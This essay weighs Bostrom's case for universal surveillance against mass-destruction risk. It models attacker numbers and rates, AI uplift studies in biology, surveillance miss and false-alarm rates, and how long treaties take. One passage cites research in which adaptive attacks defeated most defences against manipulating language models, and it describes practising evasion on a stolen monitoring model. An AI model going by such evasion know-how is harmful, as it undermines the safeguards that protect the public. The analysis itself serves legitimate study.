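A chokepoint exists only where something is scarce. Nothing was scarce in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, so chokepoints would have been useless there. In biology and AI, benchtop machines and cheaper training are gradually removing the scarcity, so Bostrom is right that the protection chokepoints provide may be temporary.

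Partial measures work better when combined with defences. Screening that stopped 72 per cent of attackers would reduce the number who got through by a factor of 3.6. If cleaner air and better hospitals also raised the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization tenfold, the combined factor would be 36. On Bostrom's even spread, this would remove between 26 and 52 per cent of the risk. That is far from the general protection he wants, but it is a large gain from measures that place almost no burden on most people and that a government could begin now. The estimate optimistically assumes that attackers cannot switch to a weapon that neither measure covers.

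### Whether the limits would last

Critics of surveillance object to these proposals because limits tend to erode. Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use data from its Covid contact-tracing programme only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public anger, parliament restricted police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime, which still allowed more than the government had promised.

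Warrants are the traditional safeguard. The American court that rules on requests for surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists approved more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. It seems to have approved them with little scrutiny, although its presiding judge said in 2013 that over one period it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. Judges who hear only the government's side, in secret, are probably a weak check even when they are conscientious.

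Expiry dates have a slightly better record. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which gave investigators access to business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it several times, and meanwhile the secret court interpreted it to allow the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020. The expiry date helped by forcing Congress to vote, but the votes changed little until Snowden revealed the bulk collection to the public.

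These cases count more heavily against some forms of monitoring than others. The telephone records and the contact-tracing data were useful for other purposes because they showed whom people knew and met. A record of DNA orders contains very little information about anyone's politics or friends, so a government that removed every legal limit on it would gain little power over its opponents. Video and sound from devices worn around everybody's neck would have no such built-in limit on abuse, so the safeguards would depend entirely on rules and keyholders that a determined government could replace.

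## How many people could cause mass destruction, and how many would

Surveillance of everyone makes sense as a safeguard only if private individuals will one day be able to cause mass destruction and some of them will do it. The danger depends on how many people have the means and how likely each is to use them. Nobody has measured either number directly, but there is more evidence on both than participants in the debate usually use.

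### The arithmetic

If *p* in the earlier calculation is the probability that each of the *N* capable people attacks in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − e^(−*Np*).

| People with the means | Yearly chance of an attack if *p* is one in a million | Median wait | Yearly chance if *p* is one in 100 million | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 69 years | 0.01 per cent | 6,900 years |
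| 100,000 | 9.5 per cent | 7 years | 0.1 per cent | 690 years |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | 8 months | 1 per cent | 69 years |
| 10 million | over 99.99 per cent | 25 days | 9.5 per cent | 7 years |

The risk depends only on the product of *N* and *p*, so a hundredfold rise in *N* increases it as much as a hundredfold rise in *p*. A yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes a 63 per cent risk over a century. If mass destruction would take hundreds of attacks, as with the bombs in "easy nukes", the useful figure is *Np* itself, the expected number of attacks each year.

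In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used the same reasoning to estimate how long technological civilizations survive, which might explain why astronomers have found no sign of any others. He assumes that the first attack ends civilization, which gives a median survival time of about 0.7 divided by *Np*. He counts only people who can both make and deliver a weapon, so for nuclear weapons he puts *N* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Better defences would lower *N*, and AI systems that could make and deliver a weapon would raise it.

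To guess at *N* for a future biological weapon, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had the means, the median survival time would be about four years with a *p* of one in a million, 39 years with one in ten million and nearly 4,000 years with one in a billion. His conclusion that humanity has decades to centuries left therefore depends on the value of *p*, for which he offers no data. He also admits that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms today.

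The model leaves out growth in *N*. If *N* grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

In an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos generalizes, humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, but civilization in Bostrom's sense would be gone almost at once. Cooper supposed that ten billion people each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing an agent that killed about half of humanity, which implies about a thousand attacks in the first year. Presumably only a small remnant of humanity would be alive for most of the 8,000 years, surviving because fewer people means fewer attackers.

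### Who would do it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people today, but he gives no data for this. The figure is a share of the population, not a yearly rate. If each of those people would act within about ten years of getting the means, the yearly rate *p* would be one in ten million.

Most violent people do not want to destroy the world. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) pointed out that most terrorists have political aims that require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by ending humanity. The exceptions Torres lists are apocalyptic believers, some radical environmentalists, people like school shooters who want to kill as many others as possible before they die, and people who think the only moral aim is to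 minimize suffering and so conclude that nobody should exist. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorted such people by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction.

This supports the sceptics' claim that very few people want a global catastrophe. Governments can often deter or bargain with people who use violence for a purpose. Those who want destruction for its own sake are a much smaller group, and they usually find it hard to recruit capable colleagues. That difficulty may reduce the danger to almost nothing if the weapon needs a skilled team, but it helps much less if one person can make the weapon alone.

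Airline pilots offer a rough check on *p*, because each has the means to kill a hundred or more people. Official investigators blamed a pilot's deliberate act for crashes in Morocco in 1994, Namibia in 2013 and the French Alps in 2015, and suspicion fell on the pilots in at least two other crashes in the late 1990s. If there were on average about 200,000 airline pilots over the past thirty years, that is one such act per one to two million pilot-years. This is surprisingly close to Bostrom's guess, even though airlines screen their pilots. But these pilots seem mainly to have wanted to die, and most would probably not have chosen to kill a million people.

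American mass shootings suggest a lower figure. In recent years, about six people a year have shot and killed four or more others in a public place, out of roughly 260 million adults in a country where guns are easy to buy. That makes *p* about one in 40 million.

If the means of mass destruction were as common as glass and batteries, even the lower rate would produce around 150 attackers a year among the world's nearly six billion adults, enough to destroy the hundreds of cities that Bostrom imagines being lost within a few years. If only 10,000 specialists had the means, the same rate would produce one attacker every 4,000 years. Disagreement about how many people would attack therefore matters very little for weapons that anyone can make, but a great deal for weapons that only experts can make.

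Accidents could raise *p* far above any of these figures. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so in a decade is over 99 per cent. Each person's *p* is then about 0.1 per cent a year, a thousand times higher than one in a million. That rate is not absurd, because careful people make mistakes far more often than they commit murder. Sotos includes accidents in his *p*, and notes that a strain of influenza preserved in a laboratory has already caused a pandemic, in which he fell ill in 1978.

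### What happened to the groups that tried

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that wanted to bring on an apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but that only about a dozen people in its inner circle personally carried out its crimes. Others helped staff the weapons plants, often probably without knowing what the plants were for. The leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have shifted his aim from surviving the apocalypse to causing it after his party won hardly any votes in the 1990 election.

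The Aum Shinrikyo sect had millions of dollars, and a man with doctoral training in virology led its biological programme. It sprayed many tons of liquid around Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, made nobody ill. One member nearly drowned in a fermenting tank and showed no symptoms. The sect then killed about a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

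Al-Qaeda had even less success. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, reports that the group gave the work to a man whose relevant experience was testing blood and urine for the Malaysian army. It also paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to obtain equipment and a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. Islamic State made mustard gas in 2015, while it controlled the city of Mosul and had plenty of money, but the gas was of poor quality and nobody reported a death from it. No non-state group had made a chemical weapon of this kind since Aum, about 22 years earlier.

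Leitenberg concluded that the threat of terrorists using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was very low. He complained that official American threat assessments modelled how a high-quality weapon would spread but did not cover who could have made or obtained one. The terrorism researchers Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman similarly find that several violent groups have shown an interest in threatening humanity's existence in the past, but that their ambition has "vastly outweighed" their capability.

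The exception is the anthrax letters of 2001. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the sender already had the pathogen and years of experience working with it. But the letters advised the recipients to take penicillin, so he was probably not trying to kill as many people as possible.

These cases suggest that skill and materials have been the main barrier, since Aum and Al-Qaeda both had the will. They are reassuring about *N* in the past, but they are weak evidence about a future in which the skill is easy to acquire. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the work, and he warns that later groups may be less inept. Aum also shows that the simple model is wrong to treat *p* as a fixed trait of independent individuals, because one leader persuaded a dozen people, and a charismatic figure could raise *p* among thousands at once.

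### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming steadily more destructive, a view held by many people in the technology industry. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had compared the lethality of weapons per dollar and found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

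Kelly's claim is a little too strong, because one person can now crash an airliner, which nobody in the ancient world could do. But it is closer to the truth than it sounds, because arson is an ancient method, and in 2003 one man killed 192 people by setting fire to a subway train in South Korea.

Hanson also worries that very unlikely but extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal make a related point about AI. In their experience of environmental debates, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and they want each step on the supposed path to catastrophe checked carefully. The failures of Aum and Al-Qaeda at such steps support their case.

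Still, a missing trend is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because dangerous inventions may arrive as jumps. In March 1945 the most powerful conventional bomb weighed ten tons, and in August a bomb exploded over Hiroshima with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Nobody could have predicted this by extending a graph of earlier bombs. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* accepts that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group killed five people, but argues that one could someday kill everybody because the knowledge, talent and resources required keep falling. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same case in an interview quoted at the start of Thorstad's (2023) critique, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Ord says that as biology spreads to more people, the pool that might include somebody who wants to kill everyone grows thousands or millions of times larger.

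Ord's argument depends on how *N* grows, which is measurable. By the same argument, *p* may also change as *N* grows. Scientists with careers and colleagues have a lot to lose, and employers have vetted many of them. The lonely and angry young men who commit school shootings rarely have laboratory skills. If a technology gives them those skills, the people who gain the means to cause mass destruction may be more dangerous on average than those who already had it.

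### Knowing how and being able to

AI could increase *N* quickly by teaching people what only specialists know. The best public test so far is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Half of the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

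Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People with AI were more successful at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

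If AI multiplied *N* by 1.4, from 10,000 to 14,000, the yearly risk at a *p* of one in a million would rise from 1 to 1.4 per cent. Reaching 63 per cent would take a hundredfold increase in *N*. The estimated gain for completing all three main tasks was only a factor of 1.3, so small gains at each step do not seem to multiply into a large one, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at each task.

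The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. With the actual results, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture to the AI, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attack would be, since it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require people to combine the steps into one project.

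Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used models of the same generation, had up to 13 hours for each problem, and did better than experts on several tests. The models often did better still when they worked alone. In 2025 Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious danger. Later that year Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models made non-experts nearly five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus.

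Claude Opus 4, which looked dangerous on paper, was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where it made little difference. Aum's scientists likewise read the literature and still could not do the work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can hardly write it down. This barrier might disappear if machines did the work, and Hong and colleagues note that their results may not hold for AI connected to automated laboratories.

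They also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. AI might most help people who have a biology degree but lack one or two specialist skills, and these people far outnumber experts. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, it is hard to identify the barriers to a biological attack and even harder to know whether AI is reducing them.

Hacking has no such barrier, since a program that describes an attack correctly can usually carry it out. The British institute found that models completed about 10 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about 50 per cent in 2025, and by 2026 one model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. *N* is therefore probably rising fastest for cyberattacks. But it is hard to see how a cyberattack could kill 15 per cent of humanity, and even the botnet that Amodei fears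 would fall far short of Bostrom's economic threshold.

### What an empty record can tell us

No small group has ever killed even ten thousand people with a weapon it made. If a thousand people had the means to do much worse over the past thirty years, that would amount to 30,000 person-years. Let *p* be the chance that any one of them would carry out such an attack in a given year. The chance of seeing no attack would be 97 per cent if *p* were one in a million, and over 99.99 per cent if it were one in a billion. The record therefore hardly distinguishes between these two values, although they imply very different futures once a million people have the means. It does count against much higher values, since the chance of no attack would be only 5 per cent if *p* were one in 10,000. The absence of an attack that ended civilization is not evidence about the odds, because nobody could look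 back on a record that included one.

Sceptics can point out that many people have long been able to do lesser harm, such as poisoning a reservoir or derailing trains, but rarely do. That is good evidence that *p* is low for ordinary people, or that the police and practical difficulties stop more plots than the public realizes. It does not show that *p* is low enough. If *p* were one in 100 million, a weapon that ten million people could make would still have about a 10 per cent chance of being used each year.

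Experiments could settle much of the question about *N*. Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial each year with the latest models, include people who have some training, and allow more time. They would need more participants, because if 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, reliably detecting a doubling would take about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers could also give Hanson the data series he asks for by recording how many people, months and dollars it takes to complete the same harmless but difficult project every few years. A steep fall in these figures would show that the means of mass destruction were spreading, while little change would support Hanson.

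No experiment can measure *p* for mass destruction. Estimates now span about two orders of magnitude, and better data on the plots police have stopped, and on how people behave in jobs where many lives depend on them, could narrow that range. *N* could change by much more. It may grow from a few hundred specialists to millions of people within a few years of one discovery, so it is more urgent to watch. The public evidence lags behind, since Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, when the developers had already released newer models.

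## Whether monitoring could stop every attempt

If the means of mass destruction spread to everybody, the case for universal surveillance would depend on how many attackers it could stop. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be 8,200 people in a population of 8.2 billion. If all of them tried to attack within ten years and no threat of punishment deterred them, police who intercepted 99.9 per cent would let about eight through.

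In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, eight people setting off bombs would fall far short of his threshold for devastation. But if a pathogen has to be released only once, eight attackers would do as much damage as 8,200.

### How few misses would be enough

If *R* people would attack and the system misses each with probability *m*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−*Rm*). To keep this below 1 per cent, *Rm* must be no more than about 0.01.

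| Would-be attackers over ten years | Attackers who get through if police stop 99.9 per cent | Highest miss rate that keeps the chance of any success below 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 (one person in a million) | 8 | about 1 in 820,000 |
| 820 (one in 10 million) | 0.8 | about 1 in 82,000 |
| 82 (one in 100 million) | 0.08 | about 1 in 8,200 |

The standard is this extreme only when almost anyone can make the weapon and one use is enough to cause a catastrophe. But the 1 per cent in the table covers only ten years, and over a century it would add up to nearly 10 per cent.

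It would be very hard to check that a system met the standard. Testers can stage plots and count how many the system misses, but to be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 1 in 820,000, they would need the system to catch every one of about 2.5 million staged plots. Tests of existing security have found much higher miss rates. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake explosives or weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners examine one passenger at a time and know what they are looking for.

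### False alarms

Suppose the software wrongly flags one person in 10,000 each day, so that an average person sets off a false alarm once in 27 years. That would still produce 820,000 false alerts a day, alongside about two real ones, since 8,200 attackers spread over ten years come to 2.2 a day. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 26,000 people working eight hours every day, or roughly 40,000 employees allowing for weekends and holidays. The world could easily afford that many, which is about a hundredth of the workforce needed to give every person five minutes of an officer's attention each month.

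Software that accurate would be difficult to make. If it classified each minute of every person's sixteen-hour waking day separately, it would make 7.9 trillion classifications a day.

| Share of innocent minutes that the software flags | Alerts a day | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 790,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 7.9 million | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 79 million | 2.5 million |
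| 1 in 10,000 | 790 million | 25 million |

False alarms would also make the reviewers worse at their job. At 820,000 alerts a day, only one alert in 365,000 would be real, so a reviewer who handled 32 a day would meet a real plot about once in 50 years. People are bad at noticing things they almost never see. "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, found that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display, and a surveillance agency could insert staged plots among the alerts.

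A second AI model could review the alerts before any person saw them. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 99 per cent of the real plots, the number of alerts needing human review each day would fall from 820,000 to about 8,200, which 260 people could handle. But the second model would also dismiss 82 of the 8,200 real attackers, ten times as many as would get past a system that stopped 99.9 per cent. To meet the standard for a pathogen that needs only one release, the second model could wrongly dismiss no more than about one real plot in 820,000, even if the first model had missed none.

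The agency could instead use the second model only to rank the alerts, so that reviewers reached the most worrying ones within minutes. This would discard no alerts, but people would still have to review all 820,000.

### What better software would not fix

Software can find only preparations that look different from innocent activity. Preparations in the "easy nukes" scenario would stand out, because few people have another reason to arrange glass, metal and a battery in that way. But a person growing a dangerous microbe moves much like a person growing a harmless one, and video would not show which microbe is in the flask, so the software would also need records of what the person had read and ordered. It would also miss a new technique until somebody told its engineers what to look for, and by then more people would know how to use it.

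Gaps in coverage limit the whole system, however good the software is. If every device worked 99.99 per cent of the time, 820,000 people would be unobserved at any moment, and a plotter could arrange to be one of them. If two monitoring systems each missed one plot in a thousand, and their failures were independent, together they would miss one in a million, but both would miss a plotter who had left his devices at home.

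The people and models doing the watching can also fail. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 and searched the FBI's own case files to see whether anyone suspected him. A corrupt reviewer could check surveillance files for a plotter in the same way. People can also learn to fool the software. In "The Attacker Moves Second" (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against the manipulation of language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. A plotter who experimented on a working surveillance system would risk being caught, but one who stole a copy of its model could practise safely and then tell others what he had learned.

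Finally, the police have to act in time on what they know. By early 1995, Japanese police had evidence linking Aum Shinrikyo to nerve gas and were preparing to raid it. The sect learned of the raid and attacked the Tokyo subway before it took place. If the weapon had been the pathogen in Bostrom's example, finding the plotters would have hastened its release.

### The record of real programmes

No government has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon. The closest American precedent is the bulk collection of telephone records that Snowden revealed in 2013. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathered records of nearly all the calls handled by certain telephone companies, showing who called whom, when and for how long. Once an official found reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up the numbers in contact with it, then the numbers in contact with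 those, and then one more round. If each number is in contact with a hundred others, three rounds cover about a million numbers.

Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, told Congress what the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which he chaired, had found when it reviewed this programme. The board is an independent agency that examines American counterterrorism programmes and can see classified files. It had not found "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise it mostly duplicated the FBI's work. Two of the board's five members disagreed with part of the analysis and with two of its twelve recommendations.

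In 2015 the NSA's phone records programme was replaced by a narrower one, which still took in 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million telephone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Only 15 intelligence reports cited the records, and two of those gave the FBI information it did not already have (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The FBI looked into one person and dropped the matter, and it opened one foreign intelligence investigation. The programme cost about $100 million, the New York Times reported. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the law.

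A programme that starts from particular suspects has a much better record. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of chosen foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. In a 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted about thirty cases in which this collection gave the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and about twenty in which it supported an existing investigation. These cases led to well over a hundred arrests.

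In September 2009, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he and his accomplices planned to bomb the subway within the week. The plot was real, and Zazi later pleaded guilty, though much of the evidence for the NSA programme's value came from the intelligence agencies themselves.

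Investigators in these cases usually began with one suspect and followed that person's contacts to others. This method works well against organizations but badly against the attacker Bostrom worries about most, who may belong to no group and contact no one. To catch him, a government would have to watch people it had no reason to suspect, and telephone records did not help with that. Bostrom could fairly reply that a list of calls shows much less than a camera trained on someone's hands.

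There is less evidence for the value of searching the Section 702 database for information about Americans. Fortune (2023) quoted the board's finding that the government had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. The board also said that the government could not identify a single criminal prosecution that arose from them, according to passages from the same report collected by the Brennan Center, which wants tighter limits on the programme.

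Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the board had only one of its five members left after President Trump removed three Democrats. In a report that April, the board's staff praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI's reluctance to search for Americans could cause it to miss threats. The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The large drop after 2023 would be a good test of the warning if the government published what the FBI missed as a result.

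The FBI's compliance record gives a rough idea of how reliable a closely supervised organization can be. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance with the rules for these searches at 98.9 per cent. Breaking a search rule is different from missing a plot, but an error rate of 1.1 per cent is about nine thousand times the miss rate that the pathogen example would allow. Actual compliance may have been lower, since the surveillance court had reportedly found, eight days before the date on the fact sheet, that search filters were letting analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records.

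### Why data mining disappointed

After the attacks of 2001, American officials hoped that software could find terrorists by looking for unusual patterns in large databases. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Unless it is clear what a threatening pattern looks like, software will find many more unusual but innocent patterns than plots, and produce more false leads than any reasonable number of investigators could follow.

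The committee compared using software to find terrorists with using it to detect credit card fraud, which it does well. Banks see a lot of fraud and soon learn which of their suspicions were right, so they can train the software on the results. They can also tolerate a few mistakes, because a telephone call usually clears up a false alarm and a missed fraud costs only money. Terrorists are so rare that an agency seldom learns whether its software was right.

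The committee was even more sceptical about reading intentions from behaviour. It found fairly strong scientific support for linking physical signs to simple emotions, weak support for detecting deception, and none for detecting terrorist intent or beliefs. But it thought searching for patterns known from earlier plots could be useful if people checked the results before anyone acted on them.

These conclusions are a weaker objection to Bostrom's system than they first appear. The committee distinguished a person's intentions, which investigators have to infer, from their capabilities, which investigators can see in what the person buys and learns to do. Software that recognized somebody assembling a known weapon would be detecting a capability. The committee's objections are strongest for weapons that nobody can describe in advance, and Bostrom wants his system to protect against those too.

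### What cameras have achieved

Researchers have studied cameras against ordinary crime more thoroughly. *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, collects the systematic reviews. A 2009 review of 44 studies found that crime fell by 16 per cent in areas with cameras, compared with similar areas without them, and by 51 per cent in car parks. A 2019 review of 76 studies also found a modest reduction overall. In that review, crime fell significantly where somebody actively watched the screens, but not where the cameras only recorded.

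Even in car parks, cameras only halved crime. Stopping half of all attackers would reduce the risk of devastation by 5 to 10 per cent under Bostrom's assumption of an even spread. The comparison is loose, because these cameras covered small areas and worked mostly by discouraging thieves. None of the studies tested a nationwide network or the ability to intercept a planned attack.

### What AI had changed by 2026

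AI has made it far cheaper to examine records that nobody previously had time to look at. "ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks" (Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli, 2023) found that the chatbot classified tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than hired online workers, at a cost of less than a third of a cent per classification. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as capable as that chatbot fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

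Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reported that more than two dozen campaign groups had warned that AI made it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data. The groups were lobbying for a warrant requirement, but the price figures support their claim about cost.

Monitoring everyone by video is still expensive. At ten cents per million tokens, a model that used 250 tokens per frame and looked at one frame a second for sixteen hours a day would cost about $530 a year per person, or $4.3 trillion for everybody. Looking at one frame every ten seconds would cut the total to about $430 billion, and it would fall further if a simple program in the device passed on only unusual minutes. Cost will probably not prevent this kind of surveillance for long.

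Accuracy has improved most where software is given an exact target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition on a database of more than 26 million photographs. The best software failed to find the right person in 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and in 0.2 per cent in 2018. Face recognition is less accurate with live street cameras. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023, it recognized 89 per cent of the people on a watchlist who walked past. With a list of 10,000 faces, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000.

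The police can reduce false alarms by setting facial recognition software to ignore doubtful matches, though more wanted people will then go unnoticed. The Metropolitan Police reported only ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. At that rate, scanning everyone in the world once a day would produce about 26,000 false alerts a day. That would be easy to manage, but the software only has to decide whether a face is on a list, not whether someone is preparing an attack.

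Recognizing what somebody is doing is harder. In 2018 Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah published a test using 1,900 surveillance videos, some of ordinary scenes and some of robberies, fights, arson and other incidents. Software scores each frame for how abnormal it looks, and the test measures how often a frame from an incident scores higher than an ordinary one. Their method reached 75 per cent, and the best methods of 2024 about 88 per cent. The latest models may do considerably better, but ranking one pair in eight wrongly is far from wrongly flagging only one minute in ten million.

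Existing systems also raise many alarms that are false or can't be confirmed. Chicago's inspector general examined about 50,000 alerts issued between January 2020 and May 2021 by ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in about 9 per cent of cases, although the company's staff had reviewed the sounds before passing them on. Some of the other alerts were probably real shots that left no trace. In 2024 New York tried AI weapon scanners in subway stations. They made 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. One false alarm in 23 scans is tolerable at a courthouse door, but scanning everyone in the world once a day at that rate would produce about 350 million false alarms each day.

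There is much less public evidence on whether AI can pick out a real plot. There are few plots to test it on, as was also true in 2008. A government could get better evidence by hiring people to stage realistic plots with harmless materials, then publishing how many the software caught and how many innocent people it flagged.

### What partial coverage could still do

Monitoring that fails to stop every attempt can still deter some people and slow others down. Members of the apocalyptic residual may not care about prison, but their suppliers, landlords and accomplices usually do. Imperfect monitoring also does not simply push crime elsewhere. The 2019 review of camera studies found displacement in only 6 of 50 studies, while in 15 the benefits spread to nearby areas. The National Research Council's committee argued that terrorists learn from experience, so if investigators can recognize methods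 that worked before, plotters have to try unproven ones and are more likely to fail.

Weak monitoring also has many chances to detect a long project. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance each week of detecting any one plotter. It would almost certainly miss a lone attacker who needs a single afternoon, but it would have 260 chances to detect a team of five working for a year, as in Bostrom's example of "moderately easy bio-doom". If these chances are independent, the probability of missing all five people for the whole year is 0.95^260, or about 1 in 600,000, which is close to the standard for a single-release pathogen.

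The assumption of independence is very generous to monitoring, because if one team in a hundred learned to avoid notice completely, at least 1 per cent of teams would get through however long they took. Still, the calculation shows how controls on materials and skills can help even when they only slow an attacker down. The same weak monitoring would catch a lone attacker about 19 per cent of the time if he needed a month, and about 93 per cent of the time if scarce equipment stretched his work to a year.

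## Whether states would agree, and in time

Even if surveillance caught nearly every plotter, it would protect the world only if every state used it or found another way to stop its own citizens. Bostrom's remedy therefore depends on agreement between governments, and he thinks it would be a mistake to count on reaching it after a danger appears. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay a treaty for decades. Bostrom imagines a government having only hours or days to switch on surveillance. If the warning were that short, only powers that governments already had could help.

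Bostrom claims that agreement is slow and that rival states may never reach it. Starting early solves only the first problem, so the second needs a different response.

### Four dangerous technologies

| What states tried to agree on | Start | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | American plan, 1946 | No agreement | Talks stalled after two years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, 1958 | Opened for signature in 1968 | 10 years |
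| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal, 1968 | Opened for signature in 1972 | 4 years |
| Inspections under that convention | Formal talks, 1995 | No agreement | Talks collapsed after six years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientific warning, 1974 | Signed in 1987 | 13 years |

If a visible danger had a 10 per cent chance each year of ending in disaster, the world would have about a 66 per cent chance of avoiding disaster during four years of talks, 35 per cent during ten and 25 per cent during thirteen.

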